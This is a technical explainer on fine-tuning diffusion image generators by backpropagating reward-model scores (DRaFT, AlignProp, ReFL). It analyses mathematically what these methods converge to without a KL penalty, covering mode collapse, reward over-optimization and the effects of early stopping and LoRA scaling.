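# What direct reward backpropagation through diffusion sampling converges to without a KL penalty

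## How DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL train an image generator, and what they leave out

Direct reward backpropagation fine-tunes an image generator using a second neural network, the reward model, which scores the generator's images. The score depends smoothly on the image, and the image depends smoothly on the generator's weights, so calculus gives the small change in each weight that would raise the score. Training repeats this update many times.

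Three groups published versions of this in 2023. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues) introduced ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning). *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues) followed with DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues) with AlignProp. All three groups worked on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

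DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL all train the generator to raise the average score of its images. People who train language models against a reward model commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the best output distribution for that combined objective has a known formula. The formula doesn't apply without the penalty. Where training ends up without it, and how far practices such as stopping early can substitute for it, are separate questions.

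### From noise to image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. At each step, a network called the denoiser takes a noisy image x_t, a prompt c and the step number t, and estimates the noise in x_t. We write this estimate as ε_θ(x_t, c, t), where θ is the network's weights. Pretraining mixes a real captioned image x_0 with known noise ε to get x_t = a_t·x_0 + σ_t·ε, then adjusts θ to reduce the squared error between the estimate and ε. The noise schedule, which sets a_t and σ_t, runs from a clean image at t = 0 (a_0 = 1, σ_0 = 0) to almost pure noise at t = T.

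Sampling goes the other way. It starts from a Gaussian noise sample x_T and repeats two lines until it reaches x_0:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t·ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / a_t

x_{t−1} = a_{t−1}·x̂_0 + σ_{t−1}·ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

The first line is a guess at the finished image, and the second adds back slightly less noise than before. This sampler, DDIM, has no randomness beyond the starting noise x_T, so the image is a deterministic function of the model's weights, the prompt and that noise, sample(θ, c, x_T). The older DDPM sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, so its image also depends on those draws. Backpropagation works with either sampler because each noise draw is treated as a constant. Clark and colleagues used 50 DDIM steps and found that stochastic sampling gave similar results. Prabhudesai and colleagues got a higher average reward with DDIM (3.30) than with the stochastic sampler (2.97)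 after 100 epochs.

For each prompt, the pretrained weights produce a distribution of images over random noise, called the reference distribution, p_ref. In practice, p_ref includes the effect of classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that amplifies the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. The DRaFT experiments used guidance in both training and testing.

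### The reward models

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Its only input is the image, so a picture of a castle gets the same score whether the prompt was "otter" or "castle".

ImageReward, HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) and PickScore take both the image and the prompt as input. They were trained on comparisons in which people ranked images for the same prompt or picked a favourite. ImageReward used 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts, and HPSv2 used 798,090 choices. The data for PickScore came from a web app whose users generated and rated their own pairs. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues minimized the usual loss for such data, −log S(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where r is the score, c the prompt, x_w the preferred image, x_l the other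 one and S the logistic function. This loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary.

ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor match human preferences only loosely. On held-out pairs, ImageReward gave the higher score to the image people preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor. People also disagree about which image is better. In a separate sample, the researchers agreed with one another on about 71% of pairs.

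### One objective, and how to fit it in memory

With a reward model r in hand, the shared objective is

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ],

where the average runs over prompts c from a training set and noise samples x_T. AlignProp's loss is the same expression with a minus sign.

DDPO, another 2023 method, uses reinforcement learning to raise J from the scores alone. Backpropagation also uses the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, and it raises J much faster, so it also sooner reaches whatever images J favors. On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

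Backpropagating through sampling takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate values of every layer at every denoising step. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the memory needed to chain the sampling steps of Stable Diffusion at about one terabyte for a batch of one image. LoRA and gradient checkpointing reduce this. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. In AlignProp, this cuts the trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000 and halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing discards most intermediate values during sampling and recomputes them during the backward pass. DRaFT, for instance, keeps only the noisy latent (the compressed image on which Stable Diffusion works) at the start of each denoising step. Checkpointing reduces AlignProp's memory use from 512 to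 15 gigabytes, but each training step takes about twice the computation.

LoRA also lets users adjust the strength of the fine-tuning after training. The pretrained weights are unchanged, so multiplying the update BA by a factor between 0 and 1 at sampling time moves the model part of the way back to the original.

### Where each method stops the gradient

Clark and colleagues wrote a single algorithm that covers their own DRaFT methods and their version of ReFL. For the DRaFT variants, an iteration goes as follows.

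1. Draw a prompt c and a noise sample x_T.
2. Set K, the number of final sampling steps through which the gradient will flow.
3. Run the sampler from step T down to step 1. On reaching step K, declare x_K a constant, so that backpropagation cannot pass beyond it.
4. Score the finished image x_0 and compute g, the gradient of the score with respect to θ.
5. Move θ a small distance along g.

The last line of the printed listing subtracts g, which would lower the reward. The text describes gradient ascent, so the minus sign must be a mistake.

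K is the truncation length. The gradient is a sum with one term for each step that stays connected:

g_K = Σ_{t=1…K} (∂r/∂x_{t−1}) · (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ)

The second factor is the direct effect of the weights at step t, with x_t fixed, and the first factor carries that effect through the remaining steps to the score. Full DRaFT keeps all T terms, so g is the exact gradient of the reward for that prompt and noise sample, while DRaFT-K keeps only the last K terms. At K = 1, the gradient goes through a single pass of the denoiser and is −(σ_1/a_1)·(∂r/∂x_0)·(∂ε_θ/∂θ). Because every step uses the same weights, even an update from the last step alone changes the whole path from noise to image.

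DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", repeats that last step to get more reward gradients from each image. It makes n copies of the finished image, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises each in one step and sums the reward gradients. With n = 2, Clark and colleagues found it about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with about 10% more computation.

AlignProp draws K uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues adopted this method after full backpropagation made their model produce the same image across prompts within two epochs. (Full backpropagation is also the first method in the DRaFT paper, although they describe DRaFT as lacking it.) They argue that random lengths reduce the bias of truncation. However, their formula doesn't compensate for the terms that are dropped most often, so the average update still gives more weight to later denoising steps. The term for the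 last step enters nearly every update, and the term for the first step enters about one in fifty.

ReFL scores the guess x̂_0 instead of the finished image, so it optimizes an objective close to J but not identical to it. It runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen late step, then jumps straight to x̂_0. The gradient flows only through that jump. Xu and colleagues chose the range of steps by tracking ImageReward scores over 40 sampling steps. Guesses from the first 15 steps all scored low, and from step 30 onwards good and bad images were generally distinguishable, so ReFL draws from the last ten. They report that training on the last step alone was unstable, although DRaFT-1 does this and trains well.

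| Method | Steps that carry the gradient | What the reward model scores | Other term in the published loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | all 50 | finished image | none |
| DRaFT-K | last K | finished image | none |
| DRaFT-LV | last one, repeated on n re-noised copies | finished image and the n denoised copies | none |
| AlignProp | last K, with K random from 0 to 50 | finished image | none |
| ReFL, original | one, random among the last 10 of 40 | one-step guess | denoising loss on real images |
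| ReFL in the DRaFT paper | one, random among the last 20 of 50 | one-step guess | none |

### The missing term

Take one prompt, and let p be the distribution of the generator's images for it. The KL divergence of p from p_ref, written KL(p ‖ p_ref), is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over images x drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as p puts weight on images that are rare under p_ref. A KL penalty with weight β changes the objective to

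E_p[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref).

The maximizer of this expression is the tilted distribution,

p_tilt(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one line. Rearranged, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p_tilt); the first part does not depend on p, and the second is largest, at zero, when p = p_tilt.

The tilt multiplies the odds of one image over another by exp((r_1 − r_2)/β), where r_1 and r_2 are their rewards. With β = 0.1, an image whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's has odds over it about 2.7 times what they were under p_ref. An image with probability zero under p_ref keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

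DRaFT and AlignProp amount to setting β = 0. Their objective J does not contain p_ref, so the pretrained model enters only as the starting point for training. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) criticize most reward fine-tuning of diffusion models for the same omission and contrast it with the practice for language models. They regard the gradient stopping in DRaFT and ReFL as a heuristic for staying near the pretrained model, with no established link to the tilted distribution.

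The average reward does not measure how much of the variety in p_ref remains after fine-tuning, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also report DreamSim diversity. This is the mean pairwise distance between samples of the same prompt, computed on features from DreamSim, an image-similarity network. A higher value means that images vary more across seeds, but the measure does not detect when images for different prompts look alike.

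### The pretraining loss in the original ReFL

ReFL as first published is not reward alone. Xu and colleagues interleave reward updates with updates on the ordinary pretraining loss, to slow overfitting and steady the training. The two losses are

L_reward = λ·E[ φ(r(c, g_θ(c))) ]

L_pre = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

In the first loss, g_θ(c) is the generated image, and φ is a ReLU (zero for negative inputs, the identity for positive ones) that turns reward into loss. The paper doesn't state the sign inside φ, but the loss has to fall as r rises for training to raise the reward. In the second loss, z_t is a noised version of a real image from D, a set of 625,000 captioned images selected by aesthetic score from LAION-5B, a web collection. The weight λ is 0.001, and both losses use batches of 64.

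L_pre differs from a KL penalty in both its target and the images it uses. It pulls the model towards the data D rather than p_ref, so even without the reward it would move Stable Diffusion towards web images with high aesthetic scores. A KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original on images the fine-tuned model generates, while L_pre measures the denoiser's error on real images, which the fine-tuned model may no longer produce. When Clark and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to DRaFT, they penalized the squared difference between the two denoisers' predictions in the last sampling step.

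The difference can be large. Suppose for simplicity that D matches p_ref exactly, and that the model replaces half of its output for a prompt with one image whose probability under p_ref is one in a billion. L_pre behaves roughly like the negative log-likelihood of real images, so it rises by about log 2, or 0.7, because their likelihood halves. The KL divergence from p_ref is about 9.7, and it grows without limit as that one image becomes less probable under p_ref.

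The optimum also differs in shape from the tilted distribution. If L_pre were an exact log-likelihood with weight w, and the reward entered without φ, the best distribution would be w·D(x)/(μ − r(x)), with a constant μ no smaller than the highest reward. When the reward dominates, any probability left over from this formula can go to top-scoring images that are not in D. The tilted distribution gives zero probability to images that p_ref never produces.

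Later versions of ReFL mostly drop the pretraining loss. The DRaFT paper compares its method with a version of ReFL that uses only the reward gradient. *Hyper-SD* (Ren, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for sampling in one to eight steps, gives ReFL's loss as the average of −r. Its own feedback objective has no denoising loss either. It uses a hinge, ReLU(α_d − r), whose gradient vanishes once an image scores above the threshold α_d, and adds a loss from a segmentation network that compares object shapes with those in real photographs. Prabhudesai and colleagues took the ReFL baseline in their AlignProp paper from the official code and describe it as close to AlignProp with K = 1. Neither they nor Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, who summarize ReFL in *Adjoint Matching*, mention a pretraining loss, so it is unclear from their descriptions whether the ReFL in their comparisons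 included one.

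## Theory: which distributions maximize expected reward when nothing else is in the objective

Without a KL penalty or a pretraining loss, DRaFT, AlignProp and the later versions of ReFL maximize only the average reward. Gradient training may never reach the maximum, but the objective alone is enough to work out exactly which distributions of images would attain it.

### Average reward is linear in the distribution

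Fix one prompt, and suppose for now that the generator could produce any distribution p over a finite set of images. Its average reward is

E_p[r] = Σ_x p(x)·r(x).

The expected reward of a generator with distribution p is the sum of each output's probability times its reward. The rewards don't depend on p, so the expected reward is linear in p. A generator that samples from p half the time and from another distribution q the other half therefore gets exactly the average of their two expected rewards, with no bonus for mixing.

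Let r* be the highest reward and M the set of images that attain it. Moving probability from any other image into M raises the expected reward, and moving it around within M doesn't change it. So the maximum expected reward is r*, and every distribution that puts all its probability on M attains it. If M contains one image, the only optimum is to produce that image from every seed. If M contains a thousand images, spreading probability evenly over them is optimal, but so is producing the same one from every seed.

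Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made this argument about language models. They distinguish the problem from poor exploration and from a badly specified reward. Even if a model had tried every possible output, or its reward matched human preferences perfectly, its optimum would still be to produce only the best output. They also consider the objection that some tasks, such as translation, need only a single best output per input. They reply that the full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often a poor one. The objection seems weaker still for image generation, since people often draw several samples to choose among them.

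Variety affects the objective only through terms that are nonlinear in p. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee et al., 2026) discusses several such terms, including DreamSim diversity, defined as 1 − ‖E_p[z(x)]‖², where z(x) is an image's DreamSim feature vector scaled to length one. If two images have equal reward and perpendicular feature vectors, producing either one alone gives a diversity of 0 and an even mix gives 0.5, but the average reward is the same.

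Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse is a structural consequence of maximizing expected reward, even among equally good outcomes. Linearity alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that collapse within M doesn't lower expected reward. Their claim depends on how gradient training moves probability.

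Exact ties are probably rare when a neural network produces the scores, but near-ties may not be. If a thousand images score within 0.01 of r*, spreading evenly over them lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Nothing in J offsets even that small reduction, so the exact maximum is still a single image. A reward with a ceiling can make many images tie exactly. The hinge in Hyper-SD's feedback loss, for example, gives every image above its threshold the same loss, which makes M large. Even then, a generator that produces only one image from M does as well as any other.

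### The limit of a vanishing KL penalty

With a KL penalty of any weight β > 0, the tilted distribution is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a proof for language models.

If image 1 has a higher reward than image 2, the factor exp((r_1 − r_2)/β) in their odds grows without limit as β goes to 0, so the probability of image 2 relative to image 1 goes to 0. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, which is more than 10^43. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1, and the two images keep their p_ref proportions at every β.

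So the limit is p_ref restricted to its own best images. Let M_ref be the images with the highest reward among those that p_ref can produce. Then, as β → 0,

p_tilt(x) → p_ref(x)/p_ref(M_ref) for x in M_ref, and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose p_ref gives four images probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 3. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the four probabilities by e, e², e³ and e³, which gives 1.36, 2.22, 3.01 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, 7.59, gives the second row of the table.

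| Distribution | Image 1 (reward 1) | Image 2 (reward 2) | Image 3 (reward 3) | Image 4 (reward 3) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_ref | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.70 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 2.35 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.76 |
| Tilt, β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

Image 3 is three times as likely as image 4 in every row. Image 4 overtakes image 2 when β falls below 1/log(0.3/0.05), or about 0.56, because its higher reward then outweighs its lower probability under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted such a crossover in a toy problem with two peaks, whose rewards were 0.75 and 1.0 and whose log-probabilities under the reference were −4.05 and −5.95. The same calculation gives a crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and in their experiment the order of the peaks switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

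As β approaches zero, the KL penalty acts only as a tie-breaker. Every split between images 3 and 4 has an average reward of 3, but the 0.75–0.25 split has the smallest KL divergence from p_ref, log 5 (about 1.6), compared with about 3.0 for producing only image 4. Any positive β therefore favors the 0.75–0.25 split over the others. The penalty can preserve only the variety that p_ref has among the top images, so if one image is strictly best, the limiting distribution produces only that image.

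Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, state this single-image case for image generators. Their paper introduces DRIFT, a reinforcement-learning method that adds incentives for variety. They first derive the tilted distribution, on the assumption that the generator can represent any distribution for each prompt. They then divide its density at an image x by its density at the best image x*:

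p_tilt(x)/p_tilt(x*) = (p_ref(x)/p_ref(x*))·exp((r(x) − r(x*))/β).

For any x with a lower reward than x*, the ratio goes to 0 as β → 0. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, Liu and colleagues conclude that the distribution becomes a Dirac delta, with all the probability on x*.

The proof requires a unique reward maximizer x* inside the support of the reference, meaning among the images it can produce. Uniqueness is needed because with more than one maximizer, as in the four-image example, the limit is not a Dirac delta. The support condition is needed because if p_ref(x*) were zero, the ratio would have a zero in its denominator. The proof also leaves a small gap when images vary continuously, because a density that goes to zero at each point could still leave probability spread over a region. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) closes this gap by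 showing that, under mild conditions, the probability of falling short of the top reward by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

Continuous images also change how ties divide. Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, studied this limit relative to a fixed starting distribution, the role that p_ref plays here. For isolated peaks x_i of equal height, Laplace's method gives weights proportional to

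p_ref(x_i)·det(H_i)^(−1/2),

where p_ref(x_i) is now a density and H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of −r at the peak, which measures how sharply the reward falls away. A flatter peak gets more weight because more images near it score almost as well. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) derives the curvature factor without a reference density, and there peaks share the probability evenly only if their determinants agree. In high dimensions, slight differences add up. If one peak is 1% more sharply curved than another in each of 1,000 directions, and p_ref has the same density at both, the flatter peak gets about 145 times the weight.

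### Setting β to zero

Liu and colleagues write that the objective reduces to unconstrained reward maximization as β approaches zero. The objective does reduce to average reward, but its optimum need not approach the optimum at β = 0.

If we add a fifth image to the example, with p_ref = 0 and a reward of 5, the tilt gives it no probability at any β > 0. The limit as β → 0 is therefore still 0.75 on image 3 and 0.25 on image 4, with an average reward of 3. At β = 0, the only optimum is to produce image 5 every time, with a reward of 5. Even without image 5, the limit differs from the β = 0 case, where the 0.75–0.25 split is one of infinitely many optimal splits between images 3 and 4.

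A probability of exactly zero may be too strict an assumption for real diffusion models, since a network that turns Gaussian noise into images may give almost any image a tiny probability density. Suppose p_ref gives image 5 a probability of one in a billion instead of zero. The tilted distribution then gives it less than one in a million at β = 1, more than half of the total probability once β falls below about 0.105, and all of it as β approaches 0. In general, a higher reward makes up for rarity when the reward gap exceeds β times the gap in log-probability, so rarity has no effect at β = 0. If one image's log-probability is 1,000 lower than another's, a reward advantage of 2 is enough only when β is below 0.002.

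The difference matters because rewards as high as image 5's may be mistakes. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that reward models are neural networks, so adversarial examples with unwanted artifacts can get high scores. A reward model is trained on ratings and comparisons that cover only some kinds of image, and its scores for very different images are largely unreliable. A KL penalty discourages generating such images when they are rare under p_ref. Without the penalty, the optimum can be any image the network can produce, including an adversarial one.

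Reward over-optimization of this kind is a separate failure from collapse across seeds. Without a penalty, an optimal generator could produce the same excellent image for every seed, even if the reward were perfect. A generator could also maximize a flawed reward by producing varied bad images, provided they all tied for the top score.

GX-Chen and colleagues also analyze the KL penalty in the other direction, KL(p_ref ‖ p), which averages over images from p_ref. With this penalty, the optimum has the same form as for the idealized version of the original ReFL's pretraining loss, with p_ref in place of D and β in place of w, so top-scoring images that p_ref never produces can again receive probability. In the five-image example with β = 1, the first four images get 0.125, 0.10, 0.075 and 0.025, and image 5, which would get nothing under the ordinary KL penalty, gets the remaining 0.675.

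### Rewards that ignore the prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed. Over a set of training prompts, the objective is

J = E_c[ Σ_x p(x|c)·r(x, c) ].

If the generator's distribution can vary independently for each prompt c, maximizing expected reward is a separate problem for each prompt, with its own set M(c) of highest-reward images. The reward model determines whether these sets differ between prompts.

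The LAION aesthetic predictor scores the image without using the prompt, so r(x, c) = r(x) and M(c) is the same for every prompt. Suppose the highest-scoring image of all is a castle at 8.0, and the best otter picture scores 7.5. The optimal output for the prompt "otter" is then the castle. If no other image ties with it, the optimum is that same castle for every prompt and every seed. This collapse across prompts and seeds can happen even if the scores are accurate and the castle really is the more attractive picture.

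A reward that depends on the prompt can give different prompts different best images. If it subtracted 2 points from a picture that didn't match its prompt, the castle would score 6.0 for "otter" and the otter picture would score higher. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore can score how well an image matches its prompt, but they don't reward variety among images for the same prompt. When each prompt has a unique best image, the optimal model produces that image for every seed. Different prompts could still share a best image if the reward model gave too little weight to the match.

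With a KL penalty, the prompt still affects the optimal distribution even when the reward doesn't depend on it, because p_ref(x|c) depends on c. If the reward is the aesthetic predictor, the tilted distribution for "otter" is the pretrained model's distribution for "otter", reweighted towards more attractive images. Castles could dominate it only if the pretrained model already generated them for that prompt and β was small enough. Without the penalty, this objective doesn't depend on the prompt at all, so the generator can ignore the prompt without lowering its expected reward.

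### What limited network capacity changes

These results assume that the generator can produce any distribution for any prompt. A real network's architecture limits which distributions it can produce, so the optimum is the one among those with the highest expected reward.

Producing a single image from every starting noise doesn't look hard in principle. The last DDIM step outputs (x_1 − σ_1·ε_θ)/a_1, which equals x* for any starting noise if the network's noise estimate at that step is (x_1 − a_1·x*)/σ_1. This estimate is a simple linear function of x_1, and it's also the correct one for a denoiser whose training set contains only x*. A network may not be able to match it exactly, so some variation across seeds could survive at the optimum. A more capable network could remove that variation and score higher.

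A network needs more capacity to produce a different best image for every prompt than to produce one image for all of them. Suppose a limited generator can produce only one image for the two prompts "otter" and "castle". Image A has rewards of 3 for "otter" and 0 for "castle", image B has 0 and 3, and image C has 2 and 2. An unrestricted generator would produce A for "otter" and B for "castle". The limited one does best with C, whose average reward of 2 is higher than the 1.5 of A or B, even though C is not the best image for either prompt. Similarly, a prompt-aware reward could lead to one image or style across many prompts if the network can't tailor its output to each.

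The scale of the reward also matters for the limited generator, because multiplying the scores for one prompt can change the optimum. If the "otter" rewards tripled, A would average 4.5 and C only 4, so the generator would do best with A for both prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt shifts J by the same amount for any generator, so ImageReward's arbitrary zero point is harmless. With unlimited capacity, neither change would affect the optimum.

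Extra capacity can preserve variety when the objective contains a term that values it. Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *A variational framework for modal estimation*, maximize an average score plus a small bonus for entropy, a measure of spread, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions. They prove that as the bonus shrinks, the best mixture still covers all the tied peaks if it has at least as many components as there are peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the opposite case, in which a single Gaussian fitted to a target with several peaks settles on one of them, while a more flexible distribution covers them all. So a KL penalty can also lose variety if the network is too restricted to represent the tilted distribution. (With a deterministic sampler there is a further obstacle, since a KL term on the sampling steps does not lead to the tilt.)

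When reward is the only term in the objective, a single component on one peak is optimal, and adding more components does not raise the average reward. LoRA limits which generators training can reach from the pretrained one, but the optimum at β = 0 is still the reachable generator with the highest average reward, however far its images are from p_ref.

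## Theory: where gradient ascent leads from a pretrained model, and what stopping or scaling it gives

The generator with the highest average reward may be very far from the pretrained model, and training may not reach it. Training starts at the pretrained weights and follows the local slope of the reward until someone stops it, so the result also depends on the starting point and the path, which are not part of J. Beyler and Bach (2026) observe in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that early methods such as ReFL and DRaFT often limit collapse with some implicit regularizer, but "without characterizing the finetuned distribution".

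Simplified cases have exact answers. The Gaussian examples below and the small numerical examples on shared weights don't come from a published source, but readers can check them by hand using only calculus.

### Images that move independently

Leave the network aside and suppose that each image is a point x, free to move in whatever direction raises its own reward fastest:

dx/ds = ∇r(x).

Here s is training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The distribution p of all the images then changes according to

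∂p/∂s = −∇·(p∇r),

which says that probability moves with velocity ∇r and is neither created nor destroyed. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein gradient flow of the expected reward. It is the steepest ascent on E_p[r] when the distance between two distributions depends on how far probability must travel to turn one into the other. In general, the velocity in such a flow is the gradient of the objective's first variation, the rate at which the objective changes as a little probability arrives at x. Passaro and colleagues point out that for expected reward this is r(x) itself, whatever p is. No image's path therefore depends on where the other images are.

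Each image climbs to the local peak above its starting point and stays there. Suppose p_ref is a standard normal distribution, and the reward has a peak of height 1 at x = 0, a valley at x = 1 and a peak of height 5 at x = 3. The 84% of images that start to the left of the valley end at the lower peak, and the other 16% end at the higher one. The average reward is about 1.6, although the optimum is 5. Raising the second peak to 500 would not move any more images to it, because the split depends only on the valley's position. The tilted distribution, by contrast, moves entirely to the higher peak as β → 0.

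Free movement also preserves any variation that the reward ignores. If the score doesn't depend on which way an otter faces, ∇r has no component that would turn it, so otters that faced left still face left. Samples therefore end up on many different local peaks and ridges of the reward, and this flow alone does not explain why a real run would end in one image or one style.

### What a KL penalty adds to the flow

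With the penalty in the objective, the first variation becomes r(x) + β·log p_ref(x) − β·log p(x), up to a constant. The extra terms give each image two additional motions. One is a pull, β∇log p_ref, towards images that the pretrained model is likely to produce. The other, −β∇log p, pushes images out of crowded regions, and it has the same effect on p as adding independent random noise to every image. An image then follows

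dx = (∇r(x) + β∇log p_ref(x))·ds + √(2β)·dω,

where ω is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Under mild conditions this process settles into p_tilt from any starting distribution. The noise lets images cross valleys, so the final share of each peak no longer depends on where the images began. Crossing a deep valley can take extremely long when β is small, however, and a penalized run may look unconverged for most of its length.

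Setting β to zero removes both the pull and the noise. Randomness in training does not replace this noise, because a different batch of prompts perturbs the weights, which all images share, while the noise in the equation is independent for each image.

In practice, methods apply the penalty to the sampling process instead of adding noise to finished images. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, proposed this as a remedy for what they call reward collapse, and Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, worked out the theory rigorously. Their method adjusts an extra push u_t during sampling and the distribution ν of the starting noise. Tang shows that the KL divergence between whole sampling paths is the average of

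½∫|u_t/σ(t)|²dt + log(ν(x_T)/p_noise(x_T)),

where σ(t) is the strength of the sampler's own noise and p_noise the usual starting distribution. The best ν is itself a tilt of p_noise, which favors starting points from which the sampler can reach a high reward at low cost. With the best push and the best start together, the finished images follow p_tilt.

Changing the starting noise matters because keeping it fixed can prevent the tilt. With a noiseless sampler such as DDIM, each x_T leads to exactly one image, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that a naive penalty on the sampling path then prevents the model from changing. Direct reward backpropagation also keeps the starting noise fixed, but without the penalty it can change the image that each noise sample produces.

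Tang also offers a weak explanation of reward collapse. His bound on the total variation distance between the tilted distribution and the data contains the term ½·exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. This term grows without limit as β → 0, but total variation can never exceed 1. Once β falls below about 1.44·r_max, the term exceeds 1 and the bound holds for any pair of distributions, whether or not collapse has occurred.

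The tilt can also be less varied in some respects than the result of free movement. Beyler and Bach take an equal mixture of two round Gaussians in the plane, centered on the horizontal axis with variances of 0.25 and 0.5, and reward points for lying close to that axis. The tilt shifts probability to the narrower Gaussian, whose share rises from 50% towards 59% as β → 0. Free movement would only squeeze both groups vertically, so each would keep its half. They also rewarded brightness in a model of handwritten digits, where Adjoint Matching, which aims for the tilt, ended with 18.0% zeros and 3.4% ones.

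### An example with an exact solution

Let p_ref be the normal distribution N(0, 1), and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − m)²/2, which peaks at m. The generator is x = az + b, where z is standard normal noise and a and b are the generator's weights. After pretraining, a = 1 and b = 0. The weight b sets the average image, and a sets how much images vary across seeds.

The average reward is J = −(a² + (b − m)²)/2, so gradient ascent gives da/ds = −a and db/ds = m − b. The solution is

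a = e^(−s), b = m(1 − e^(−s)).

Images moving independently would reach the same positions. During training, the output is normal with mean m(1 − e^(−s)) and variance e^(−2s). As training continues, b approaches m and a approaches 0, so every seed ends up giving the same best image.

The tilted distribution is N(m/(1+β), β/(1+β)). The run's mean equals the tilted mean when e^(−s) = β/(1+β). If the run stops there, its variance is β²/(1+β)², the square of the tilted variance. Since the tilted variance is below 1, the stopped model is always too narrow. Its variance falls short of the tilted variance by a fraction 1/(1+β), which grows as β shrinks.

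| β | Mean of both distributions | Variance of the tilt | Variance of the stopped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50m | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.80m | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.91m | 0.091 | 0.008 |

The missing noise accounts for this. With the penalty, an image follows dx = (m − x − βx)·ds + √(2β)·dω. If we keep the pull −βx but delete the noise, every image ends at m/(1+β), the mean of the tilted distribution, with no variance left. The noise therefore maintains the spread around that mean. An unpenalized run has no such noise, so the variance at the stopping point is whatever the ascent has not yet removed.

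When the means are equal, the narrower model has a higher average reward, so it is also sensible to compare the two at equal average reward. With m = 3 and β = 1, the stopped run then has a variance of 0.275, against 0.5 for the tilt. Its KL divergence from p_ref is 1.30, compared with 1.22 for the tilt, which has the lowest KL divergence possible at that reward. A run can therefore come close to the best trade-off between reward and KL while losing nearly half of the variance that the tilt keeps. The discrepancy disappears only at m = 0, where the reward peaks at the center of p_ref and the two families of distributions coincide.

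### Scaling a finished run

LoRA scaling multiplies the trained change in the weights by α. In the Gaussian example, a finished run has changed a from 1 to 0 and b from 0 to m, so the scaled model has

a = 1 − α, b = αm.

Early stopping follows this same curve, with α = 1 − e^(−s). Scaling a finished run by one half gives the same model as stopping at s = log 2, and scaling a partly trained run also gives a model on the curve. Scaling down therefore recovers variance only by giving up progress in the mean, at the same poor rate as stopping earlier.

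Penalizing the squared change in the weights also gives a solution of the form above. Subtracting (c/2)·((a − 1)² + b²) from J moves the optimum to a = c/(1+c) and b = m/(1+c), so α = 1/(1+c). If c = β, the mean equals the tilt's mean, and the variance is again the square of the tilt's variance.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from p_ref and proves that an optimal model moves each reference image y to the point x that maximizes r(x) − λ‖x − y‖². For the quadratic reward, this gives the same curve, with α = 1/(1+2λ). In this example, stopping early therefore amounts to penalizing the squared distance each image moves, regardless of how unlikely its destination is under p_ref.

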